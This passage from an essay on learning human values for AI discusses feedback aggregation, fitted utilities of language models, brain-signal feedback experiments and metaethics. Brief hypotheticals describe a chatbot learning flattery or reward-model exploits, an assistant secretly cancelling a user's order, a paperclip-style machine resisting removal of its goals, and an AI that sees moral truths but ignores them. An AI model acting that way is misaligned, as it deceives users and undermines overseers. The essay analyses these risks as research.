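Some of the researchers in the survey would accept its findings but deny there is a problem. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues described their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided people could supply enough feedback. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues argued that we can postpone hard philosophical questions about values until we have AI systems that can safely help with research.

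There is a good practical case for this view. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't explain why. Training on comparisons has also worked. In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Most everyday requests don't involve a conflict between what people want now and what they value, as giving up smoking does, and for those requests a theory of value might add very little.

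The defence is much weaker where people disagree or care to very different degrees. An engineer who fits one score to everybody's votes has chosen a rule for trading some people's interests against others', even if nobody discussed it. The proofs about hidden context show that more feedback of the same kind would not correct a bad rule. Engineers may not need a complete theory of value, but they do need to decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that they had aligned their model mostly with their raters' preferences and their own.

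### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's own choices in much the same way. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a coffee mug or receiving $5,000. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. The fitted utilities predicted 92% of the choices by OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for random guessing. More capable models were more consistent. The largest ones had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three. The researchers concluded that language models have developed value systems of their own.

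Smart and colleagues argue that we should not be surprised if these models behave as rational choice theory describes, because developers train them with methods drawn from it. That may explain some of the consistency, although nobody trains a chatbot specifically to rank mugs against money. A simpler explanation is that a model could learn from human writing that people generally prefer $5,000 to a mug, and repeat this when forced to choose. Its answers would fit a utility function even if the ranking affected nothing else it did.

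In the larger models, Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the fitted utility of an outcome from the model's internal activity as it processed the description. But this evidence is correlational, like the early recordings of value neurons in monkeys. A stronger test would be to alter that activity and see whether the model's choices change to match, including in tasks where nobody asks it for a preference.

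## Can brain signals be used to teach AI what people value?

A rater's vote shows which answer they chose, but not why they chose it or how much the choice mattered to them. Some neuroscientists and engineers hope to learn more by studying the brain. They could identify what the brain registers as rewarding and build some of those rewards into machines, or record people's brain activity while they judge a machine and use the recordings as feedback.

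### Copying the brain's rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for inferring the brain's reward functions, screening them, and giving AI systems only the ones we want them to have. These might include concern for others but would exclude aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. The paper's example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine told to make paper clips that turns everything into them, including people. A machine with something like a human appetite would get less reward from each extra clip, and one that cared about people would not want to hurt them.

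A limited appetite doesn't guarantee that a machine is safe, because one designed to acquire only 1,000 paper clips might still take drastic steps to stop anyone removing them. Human rewards don't always protect people either. Mineault and colleagues note that food never completely stops being rewarding, which some researchers blame for obesity where tasty food is plentiful.

The rewards are also hard to infer because they have many components, weaken as needs are met, and change over a lifetime. One suggestion is to infer them from the reward prediction errors that dopamine neurons seem to signal, but researchers would also need a separate measure of the expected reward. For example, an error of 2 could come from juice worth 6 that a monkey expected to be worth 4, or from juice worth 3 that it expected to be worth 1.

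Another approach is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's activity most resembles the brain's, in the hope that the brain has the same objective as that network. But a good match is weak evidence of a shared objective. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so they can't have been translating German.

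Even with a complete list of what people find rewarding, we would still have to choose which rewards an AI should copy. If people enjoy both helping friends and humiliating rivals, for example, someone has to decide to leave out the second.

### Adding a brain signal to ratings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more modest step, "reinforcement learning from human brain". The paper is purely theoretical, and its author works at a neurotechnology company. Raters would judge a chatbot's answers as usual while a device recorded activity in regions such as the ventral striatum, vmPFC and OFC. Engineers would then train the chatbot to maximise

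score from ratings + α × brain signal − penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

The chatbot would produce far more answers in training than anyone could read in a scanner, so a second model would have to predict the brain signal for most of them.

In the last section's example about a long flight, the raters' votes gave answer A a score about 0.4 higher than answer B, which added advice on quitting smoking. If the average brain signal were 0.6 units higher for B, B would win by 0.2 with α set to 1, but A would win by 0.1 with α set to 0.5. Whoever sets α decides how easily an unspoken reaction can outweigh a vote, and the right value can't be determined from brain recordings.

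Donoso also suggests training the reward model to predict both the ratings and the brain signal, which might make its scores more robust. Or engineers could use brain signals of a rater's confidence to give hesitant ratings less weight.

### What researchers have decoded so far

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this proposal. Ten people each judged 130 AI-generated images by pressing a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The best decoder identified the judgement from the EEG just before each press with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had excluded images that people judged differently when asked again moments later, so the result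 does not cover cases where people were unsure.

They then used the decoder to steer image generators. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, another AI model compared the image with the request and rewrote the prompt, up to five times. Five people judged the results and were satisfied with 64.8% of the first images from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.4% of the final ones. But the researchers compared the final images only with the first ones. They did not test having people press a button when dissatisfied, or rewriting prompts without any brain signal. The rewriting model could identify what was wrong with an image, while the EEG showed only whether the person was dissatisfied, so much of the improvement may have come from the rewriting.

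A button would probably have worked better than EEG. If 65 of 100 images are good and a decoder is right 80% of the time about both good and bad ones, it will send back 13 good images and accept 7 bad ones. Zhang and colleagues mainly want to help people who can't easily press a button or speak, such as some people with motor neurone disease, which is a much stronger reason to use EEG. But their participants were healthy, and the researchers used each button press to decide which two seconds of EEG to analyse. Someone who couldn't press a button would need another way to time the recording.

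The decoder may not have detected how much people valued an image. Some prompts tested taste, but others set exact requirements, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so people may often have been reacting to an obvious mistake in the image.

Other researchers deliberately look for error-related potentials, which are brief changes in the EEG when someone notices a mistake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had seen an error, and the arm received an extra reward of 1 − p. Decoders were typically right 70–90% of the time, well above chance for most people.

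Late in training, the robot arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when its feedback included brain signals. It never succeeded when its only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed reward that engineers wrote by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kim (2025) found that the arm learned faster when the brain signal had more weight.

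But the recordings came from an earlier experiment with a real robot, so the 12 people had never seen the simulated arm, and their reactions can't have determined which of its movements counted as errors. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from feedback as unreliable as a brain decoder's, but not that the robot learned what anyone wanted. Even with live recordings, an error signal would show only that something looked wrong to a person, not that the person minded.

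Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) is slower. It shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the outer part of the prefrontal cortex. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recruited 25 people to watch or control agents that landed a spacecraft, flew a bird between pipes or moved a block with a robot arm. Decoders then tried to tell from the recordings how well the agent was doing. These are their average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms:

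| | People used in training | New people | New people after calibration | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of performance | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Three levels of performance | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on new people until the researchers calibrated them on about a fifth of each person's data. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report on the same experiment, gives higher scores, about 0.77 and 0.72, for people whose data the decoders had been trained on. The results seem to depend a good deal on how researchers process the data.

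The decoders learned to predict how closely the agent's moves matched those of well-trained programs, not what participants thought of the moves. They could have succeeded by detecting effort, since controlling a spacecraft that is about to crash is hard work, or attention, since some participants found watching boring.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot. The robot learned faster when the researchers used the decoded signal to adjust its estimates of each action's long-run worth, but using the signal to adjust its reward made little or no difference. The benefit shrank when they added random errors to the decoder, so the signal seems to have helped. But the robot already had a reward for placing a cube in the right spot. The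 signal helped it learn that task faster, but the robot could not have learned from the signal whether anyone wanted the cube moved. The researchers have not yet compared their method with other kinds of human feedback.

The best candidates for value signals come from electrodes inside the brain. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) reanalysed recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of two monkeys, with an average of about 28 neurons per session. The monkeys looked at two pictures, each worth one to five drops of juice, and pressed a lever to choose. A decoder used activity from around the time a monkey looked at the second picture to predict its choice with over 70% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

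When one picture was worth at least two drops more than the other, the monkeys almost always chose it, so the amounts alone were enough to predict those choices. The neurons were more informative when both pictures were worth the same, because the decoder still predicted the choice better than chance. But it may have detected a choice that was already forming, and Hayden and Niv would question whether the neurons represent value at all. In any case, the monkey showed its choice soon afterwards by pressing the lever.

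### Reading a reaction as a value

Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is risky, because most regions respond to several things. Suppose a region responds to 80% of the answers a person likes, and also to 40% of those they dislike, perhaps because some are surprising. If they like half of all answers, there is only a two-in-three chance that they liked an answer the region responded to. Donoso replies that researchers can record several regions at once and allow for surprise, effort and other influences. That should help, but to check that they had isolated value, researchers would need to know which answers people valued, most obviously by asking them.

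Donoso also sees an advantage in some valuation signals being automatic, since they don't depend on what a person decides to report. For the smoker who wants to quit, this could be a serious drawback. A description of a cigarette might set off a craving and advice on quitting might make her uncomfortable, even if on reflection she would rather have the advice. If she were asked for a rating instead, she would at least have a moment to think.

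Training on the signal could make this worse. A chatbot rewarded for activity in valuation regions would learn to write whatever produced that activity, such as flattery or suspense. It might also find odd answers that led the model predicting the signal to overestimate it. The penalty for drifting limits how far this can go but doesn't remove the incentive. Using signs of confidence to weight people's ratings looks safer, because the chatbot would get no reward simply for exciting its readers.

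Brain signals also differ between people, so researchers often rescale each person's recordings to a common range. This could erase the information we most want, which is how strongly each person feels compared with the others. If each rater judged only the two answers about the flight, rescaling would make the majority's slight preference for A and the minority's strong preference for B look equal. If each rater judged many pairs, researchers could see that quitting mattered more to one rater than, say, the tone of a recipe, but they still couldn't tell whether it mattered more to that rater than to the others.

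Cost may be easier to manage. Companies already pay raters, and Donoso expects adding EEG to cost little extra, although fMRI would require people to lie still in an expensive scanner. Privacy is a harder problem. Raters can't choose what a recording picks up the way they can choose what to put on a form, and their employer might learn that they were tired or bored. Donoso wants stronger rules on consent and data ownership, and Zhang and colleagues call for encryption and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings. These measures could limit misuse, but raters would still have to trust whoever held the recordings.

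### What a recording would have to add

Donoso borrows a sensible rule from earlier work: brain data are worth collecting if they are easier to collect than behavioural data, or if they contain information that behaviour can't reveal. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so for most people the case for brain signals depends on the extra information, unless stopping to press a button would disrupt what they're doing.

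A decoder trained to predict button presses is unlikely to provide much of that information. It might correct an occasional mistaken press, but it will also make its own mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time, we would need a majority vote over five independent readings to be right 94% of the time.

Researchers could test whether brain recordings add anything by asking people to choose between pairs of answers and say how strongly they prefer one, while timing their responses and recording their EEG. A week later, after having time to think about the advice or try it, the same people would say which answer they were glad to have received. The researchers would then measure how much better they could predict these later judgements by adding EEG to the choices, stated preference strengths and response times. To be worth its cost, the EEG would have to help more than spending the same money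 on extra ratings. Treating the later judgement as the better guide is also a normative assumption, but many raters would probably accept it.

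## Does this work depend on moral realism?

A rater who changes her mind after a week might call her later judgement the better one. Perhaps it is better because there is a fact about which advice was good for her, and she now understands it more clearly. Or perhaps "better" only expresses her approval. Philosophers have disagreed in much the same way about right and wrong for centuries. Scientists who study values would have a serious problem if they had to wait for that disagreement to be settled.

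Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares this to bomb disposal. For a realist, an action does not become right because everyone agrees that it is, just as a bomb does not become safe that way.

Realists can accept that minds matter to morality. For example, whether it is wrong to hide a smoker's cigarettes may well depend on whether she wants them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out, the moral status of most actions depends partly on mental states such as intentions and pain. Realists deny only that an action's moral status depends on whether anyone approves of it.

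The main views disagree about a claim such as "It is wrong to sell cigarettes to children":

- Naturalist realists think it is true because of natural facts, such as facts about people's interests, which science can study. Peter Railton holds a view of this kind.
- Non-naturalist realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, think it is true because of a moral fact that nobody can reduce to the kinds of fact science studies.
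- Constructivists think that moral truths come from the reasoning of agents like us, who construct them instead of discovering them. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity.
- Expressivists think that the claim mainly expresses an attitude. For Allan Gibbard, someone who makes it is expressing their acceptance of a norm.
- Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that it tries to report a moral fact and fails, because there are no moral facts.

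Philosophers define moral realism differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and are sometimes true. This definition might include some constructivists.

### The independence argument

There is a short argument that scientists can study values without taking sides:

1. What a person values is a psychological fact about that person.
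2. Researchers can study psychological facts whether or not there are any moral facts.
3. So researchers can study what people value whether or not moral realism is true.

Similarly, a sociologist can find out how many people believe in God, and whether believers give more to charity, without knowing whether God exists.

The argument works only if "values" keeps its psychological sense throughout. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separates what someone values from what a moral standard implies, using David Hume's example of a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave agrees that cheating is unjust, and he relies on the difference between just and unjust people when he makes his plans, but he doesn't care about justice. We can describe what he values without approving of it or deciding what kind of fact injustice is.

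The more serious objection, which is to the first premise, is that we can't describe someone's values without first judging what they ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any values, so an observer has to assume something about which values make sense. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. One of his principles was that we should interpret the person as believing and desiring what, in our opinion, he ought to. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* discusses the worry that we may therefore only ever understand other people on our own terms.

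But not every "ought" is moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that there are also norms for what to believe and for how to pursue one's own ends. When we infer from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, we assume, without making a moral judgement, that she believes roughly what the evidence supports, chooses sensible means to her ends, and doesn't enjoy injections.

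We can test this by imagining two historians who disagree only about morality. One condemns slavery and the other defends it. Both could conclude from a slaveholder's letters that he valued wealth and his neighbours' respect. A historian who insisted that the slaveholder must have wanted what he morally ought to want would misread him. So a good interpreter looks for wants that are understandable in someone's circumstances, however bad those wants are. Lewis partly allowed for this by adding that what the person ought to desire might be what we would have desired in his place.

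Norms of rationality are also norms, so someone could ask what makes *them* correct. That is a fair question, but it applies to all of science, to geology as much as to psychology. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that people can argue about moral questions only if they already share some values. Railton answers that the same is true of scientific questions, because choosing between hypotheses requires standards that the evidence alone can't supply.

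But in practice, moral judgements affect how people interpret one another. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people tend to see a change they consider morally good as bringing out someone's "true self". Liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about someone's true self when they disagreed about what was good. A researcher could be making the same kind of judgement when deciding that the smoker's craving isn't part of what she "really" values, or that Huckleberry Finn's sympathy is part of what he really values. It would be safer to report separately what the smoker craves, what she wishes she wanted and what she says after learning the facts, without calling any of them her true values.

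Even a researcher who relies on a moral judgement doesn't have to be a moral realist. Expressivists make moral judgements too, but they have a different account of what they are doing. So the argument that this work doesn't depend on moral realism still holds, although studies of people's "true" values may contain moral assumptions that the researchers haven't noticed.

### What each view makes of the findings

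Realism matters more when we ask what the findings are evidence *for*.

Railton starts with what is good for a person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and homesick, and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and has all the facts about Lonnie and his situation. Railton thinks that what is good for Lonnie is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which in this case is clear fluids.

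Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for the less informed Lonnie, not what he wants for himself, because someone with perfect information has different needs. A fully informed smoker would have no use for a leaflet about the risks of smoking, but she might want her less informed self to read one.

If Railton is right, research on values is evidence about value itself. He describes Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who wants milk. Doctors can find out what milk does to someone in that state, and psychologists can find out how people's desires change as they learn more. Railton also expects people to be more satisfied when their wants match their interests. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays ill. Sinclair explains in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* that Railton doesn't claim his definitions follow from the meanings of words.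 We should judge them by how well they explain things.

This is an account of what is good for one person. Railton builds his account of moral rightness on it, roughly by asking what it would be rational to do if everyone's interests counted equally. He accepts that something cruel might be good for someone with an unusual psychology, but would still call it morally bad.

Nobody can interview Lonnie-Plus. We could give the real Lonnie more information and see what he then wants, but learning so much might change him in ways that alter what we were trying to measure. Railton notes that even asking people about their ordinary preferences can change the answer, and psychologists studying preferences that people construct on the spot found the same.

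*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, originally 1989) similarly proposes that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes she had no craving for cigarettes doesn't value them. Psychologists could help find out what people are disposed to value, but they would first need to know which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, two questions that Lewis raises. If "we" means all of humanity, and people would still differ under ideal conditions, few things may qualify as values.

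Non-naturalists draw much less from the findings, often because of an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903. Suppose psychologists showed that everyone would want to be honest if they were fully informed. We could still sensibly ask whether honesty is good, whereas nobody who understood the word "triangle" would ask whether triangles have three sides. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. But people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, and it is. So the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on realism concludes that such questions don't rule out naturalism, although critics doubt that "good" works like "water".

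For a non-naturalist, a survey of values is at most evidence about what people *believe* is good. But even non-naturalists need psychology to apply moral truths. If causing pointless suffering is wrong, we still have to find out what makes people suffer.

For many anti-realists, what people value may be the only basis for deciding what to do. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, research on those attitudes is a good way to look for them. Error theorists don't believe in moral truths, but they still have to decide how to live, and what they care about is an obvious guide. Anti-realists don't have to do whatever most people favour, though. An expressivist can learn that 80% of people disapprove of something and still approve of it.

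### Can findings about values count against realism?

Psychologists can do their work without assuming moral realism, but their findings might count for or against it. The oldest example is disagreement. Critics argue that people disagree so deeply about morality because there are no moral facts to settle the matter. Some realists reply that most of these disagreements are about non-moral facts. Two parents who disagree about vaccination may care equally about their children's health and differ only about whether the vaccine is safe. Researchers could test this reply by checking how much moral disagreement remains among people who share the same factual beliefs. If a lot remained, that would count against the reply. Other realists would say that emotion and self-interest were distorting people's judgement.

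*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses evolution to argue against realism. Street first argues that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value. Creatures that treated danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Across cultures, people tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours.

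Street argues that people inherit simpler tendencies rather than these judgements themselves. The tendencies are like those of a chimpanzee that feels drawn to help another that has groomed it, and they influence what people conclude when they reflect. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill offspring that weren't their own, and our considered moral views would be very different.

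Realists then have to explain how natural selection is related to the moral truth, and Street thinks that both possible answers fail:

- If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda, and we would need extraordinary luck to arrive at the truth. Reflection can't correct the course, because we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, and evolution has influenced those too.
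- If there is a relation, the realist has to say that our ancestors had more children because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks that there is a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of those children survived, whether or not the judgement was true.

The simpler explanation also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so a realist can hardly explain it by saying our ancestors recognised a moral truth.

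Street thinks value depends on our attitudes, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. She doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. She counts Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist because it also makes value depend on attitudes. On his account, a long life would stop being good for Ann if her attitudes changed so much that even a fully informed version of her would no longer want her to want one. But Railton jokes that his own position deserves the name "stark, raving moral realism".

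The argument depends on how strongly evolution has influenced our values, and Street acknowledges that her account of this influence is speculative. Surveys can't settle the question either, because the fact that most societies rank values similarly doesn't show how much of that ranking is innate.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune offers a realist reply that doesn't require our ancestors to have recognised moral truths. Evolution made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, sex and seeing our children do well, and we came to value those things because we enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then most of what we came to value in this way is good, because it is pleasant. If pleasure is not usually good, many of our beliefs about value are false whether or not realism is true, so the fact that realism implies they are false is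 no objection to it.

This shows that Street missed a possible relation between evolution and moral truth, but it doesn't explain how we know that pleasure is good. We feel sure that it is, but Street could say that we would feel equally sure if evolution had simply built us that way. Skarsaune argues that our other inherited tendencies have less hold on us, since many people reject revenge and bias against outsiders. Even if that is right, the reply gives a realist better support for "pain is bad" than for any particular view of fairness or justice.

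Other replies compare morality with subjects where we trust our judgement. Evolution presumably didn't select our ancestors for their ability to do advanced mathematics, yet we think we have mathematical knowledge. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response, that Street's argument would equally undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. This is awkward for Street, because she wants the evidence about evolution to be a good reason to believe her conclusion, whatever our attitudes. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the explanation Street rejects and argues that the main objections to it fail. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of realism doesn't rely on that explanation, but according to *Reason monolithism* (2023) it faces another version of the dilemma.

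If these replies succeed, they show only that realism could still be true. A psychologist can study where our values come from without taking a view on whether it is. Realism may instead depend on this research, since a realist has good reason to care what the psychologist finds.

### From what people value to what an AI should do

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" matters most when we want to use the findings. The fact that the smoker wants to quit doesn't imply that her AI assistant should help her. We also have to assume that the assistant should help people do what they want, and studying her wants can't establish that.

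Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this gap affects every method that trains AI on human behaviour. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a desire to fit in or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in every case. But this example combines two problems. The first is why the person made the choice, a psychological question we can often answer with suitable assumptions. The second is whether an AI should act on the person's commitment, which we would still have to decide even if we knew everything about their mind.

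Knowing what would be best for the smoker isn't enough either. Knoks and Slavkovik note that "good" comes in degrees while "wrong" does not. A reward function can easily represent degrees, but it might give the highest score to an outcome in which the assistant secretly cancels her cigarette order, even though many of us would say the assistant has no right to do that.

So anyone who builds an AI system has to add a moral premise. Researchers have proposed several, and only one clearly depends on moral realism.

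One proposal is to satisfy the preferences people already have. Sarma and Hay list Stuart Russell's three principles for such a machine: its only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from people's choices. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an assistant estimates that throwing away the smoker's cigarettes is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to her. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If it asks first and acts only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, provided her answer is reliable.

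Russell's proposal doesn't need realism, because it depends only on what people prefer. But "machines should give people what they prefer" is itself a moral claim, and few people would accept it without exceptions. Russell suggested in 2019 that designers might give less weight to sadistic preferences. Machines could also change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that always asks for consent, but whose users have become so attached to it that they agree to things they would once have refused.

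Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would correct people's preferences before acting on them. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer developing together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. This resembles Railton's account of Lonnie, applied to everyone at once. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't need moral realism either, because the result depends on people's attitudes.

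But there may be more than one way to improve someone's wishes. Railton hoped that we could imagine a person learning one fact at a time until they knew everything, but he acknowledged that this works only if the order makes no difference. Someone who studied the history of many religions before the theology of one might end up with different convictions from someone who did the reverse. Different starting values could also lead to different conclusions because, as Street pointed out, people reflect on their values using the values they already have. A realist would say that some of those conclusions are mistakes. An anti-realist may have no independent standard for calling them mistakes, but would still have to decide what the AI should do when they conflict.

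In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a more ambitious target, an AI that works out what is morally right and does it. This is the proposal that needs something like realism, because if there were no moral truths beyond our own attitudes, the AI would have nothing to find. Bostrom suggested that it could then fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Such an AI wouldn't have to preserve our moral mistakes. One built in a society that accepted slavery might have worked out that slavery was wrong. But we might not like its answer, since morality could require enormous sacrifices from us. Bostrom therefore considered a weaker version, in which the AI does what we would want on reflection as long as that is morally permissible.

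Spizzirri objects that even if realism is true, it gives us no method for getting from behaviour to correct values. Realists disagree about which moral claims are true. We also couldn't easily tell whether an AI had learned moral facts or only the biases of the people it had learned from. This is a strong objection to a non-naturalist who hopes to train an AI on human choices. It is weaker against Railton, whose theory suggests the method of finding out what people want for themselves as they become better informed, and whether getting it improves their lives. But we couldn't learn from anyone's behaviour that Railton's theory is the right one. Constructivists have the same problem, as Spizzirri notes, because they disagree about which procedure to follow. If realism is true, though, designers would be estimating something they could get wrong, not just deciding what they wanted.

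A sufficiently intelligent AI might not solve the whole problem for us, because it could discover moral truths without caring about them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers the possibility that AI systems will discover the same moral truths as we do and adopt them, although she doubts that this would last if we tried to control them by force. But Sarma and Hay describe Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", according to which almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Railton's Knave shows what indifference to moral truth might look like in a person, since he knows what justice is and ignores it.

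An AI might also develop moral views of its own. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) asks what would follow if future systems could work out moral principles, act on them and revise them. If such a system disagreed with us, a realist would say that at least one side was mistaken. On Lewis's theory, we would first have to decide whether "we" includes the AI.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to pick the one true moral theory, because people would still disagree about which theory was true. He discussed three ways to find such principles: starting from beliefs that many cultures already share, such as support for human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society; and combining people's views by voting. *Model Monitoring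 in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis that draws on Gabriel's work, describes a "minimalist" aim for alignment, which starts from the observation that pursuing almost any single measure while ignoring everything else could harm people.

Gabriel's approach doesn't need realism, and realists can support it too. But designers would still have to decide what counts as fair. In the 60–40 split over whether a chatbot should mention help with quitting, for example, the majority would vote to leave it out, but people who didn't know which group they would be in would probably choose to include it.

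Spizzirri thinks that any fixed target will eventually fail, because AI systems change the world the target was meant for. For example, "transparency" no longer has one obvious meaning when a system can give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. Spizzirri recommends systems whose values keep developing through contact with people. That might keep them up to date, but values can also change for the worse. An assistant might stop mentioning the risks of smoking because it has learned that its user already knows them, or because she is friendlier when it leaves them out. Someone would have to decide which of these changes is an improvement.
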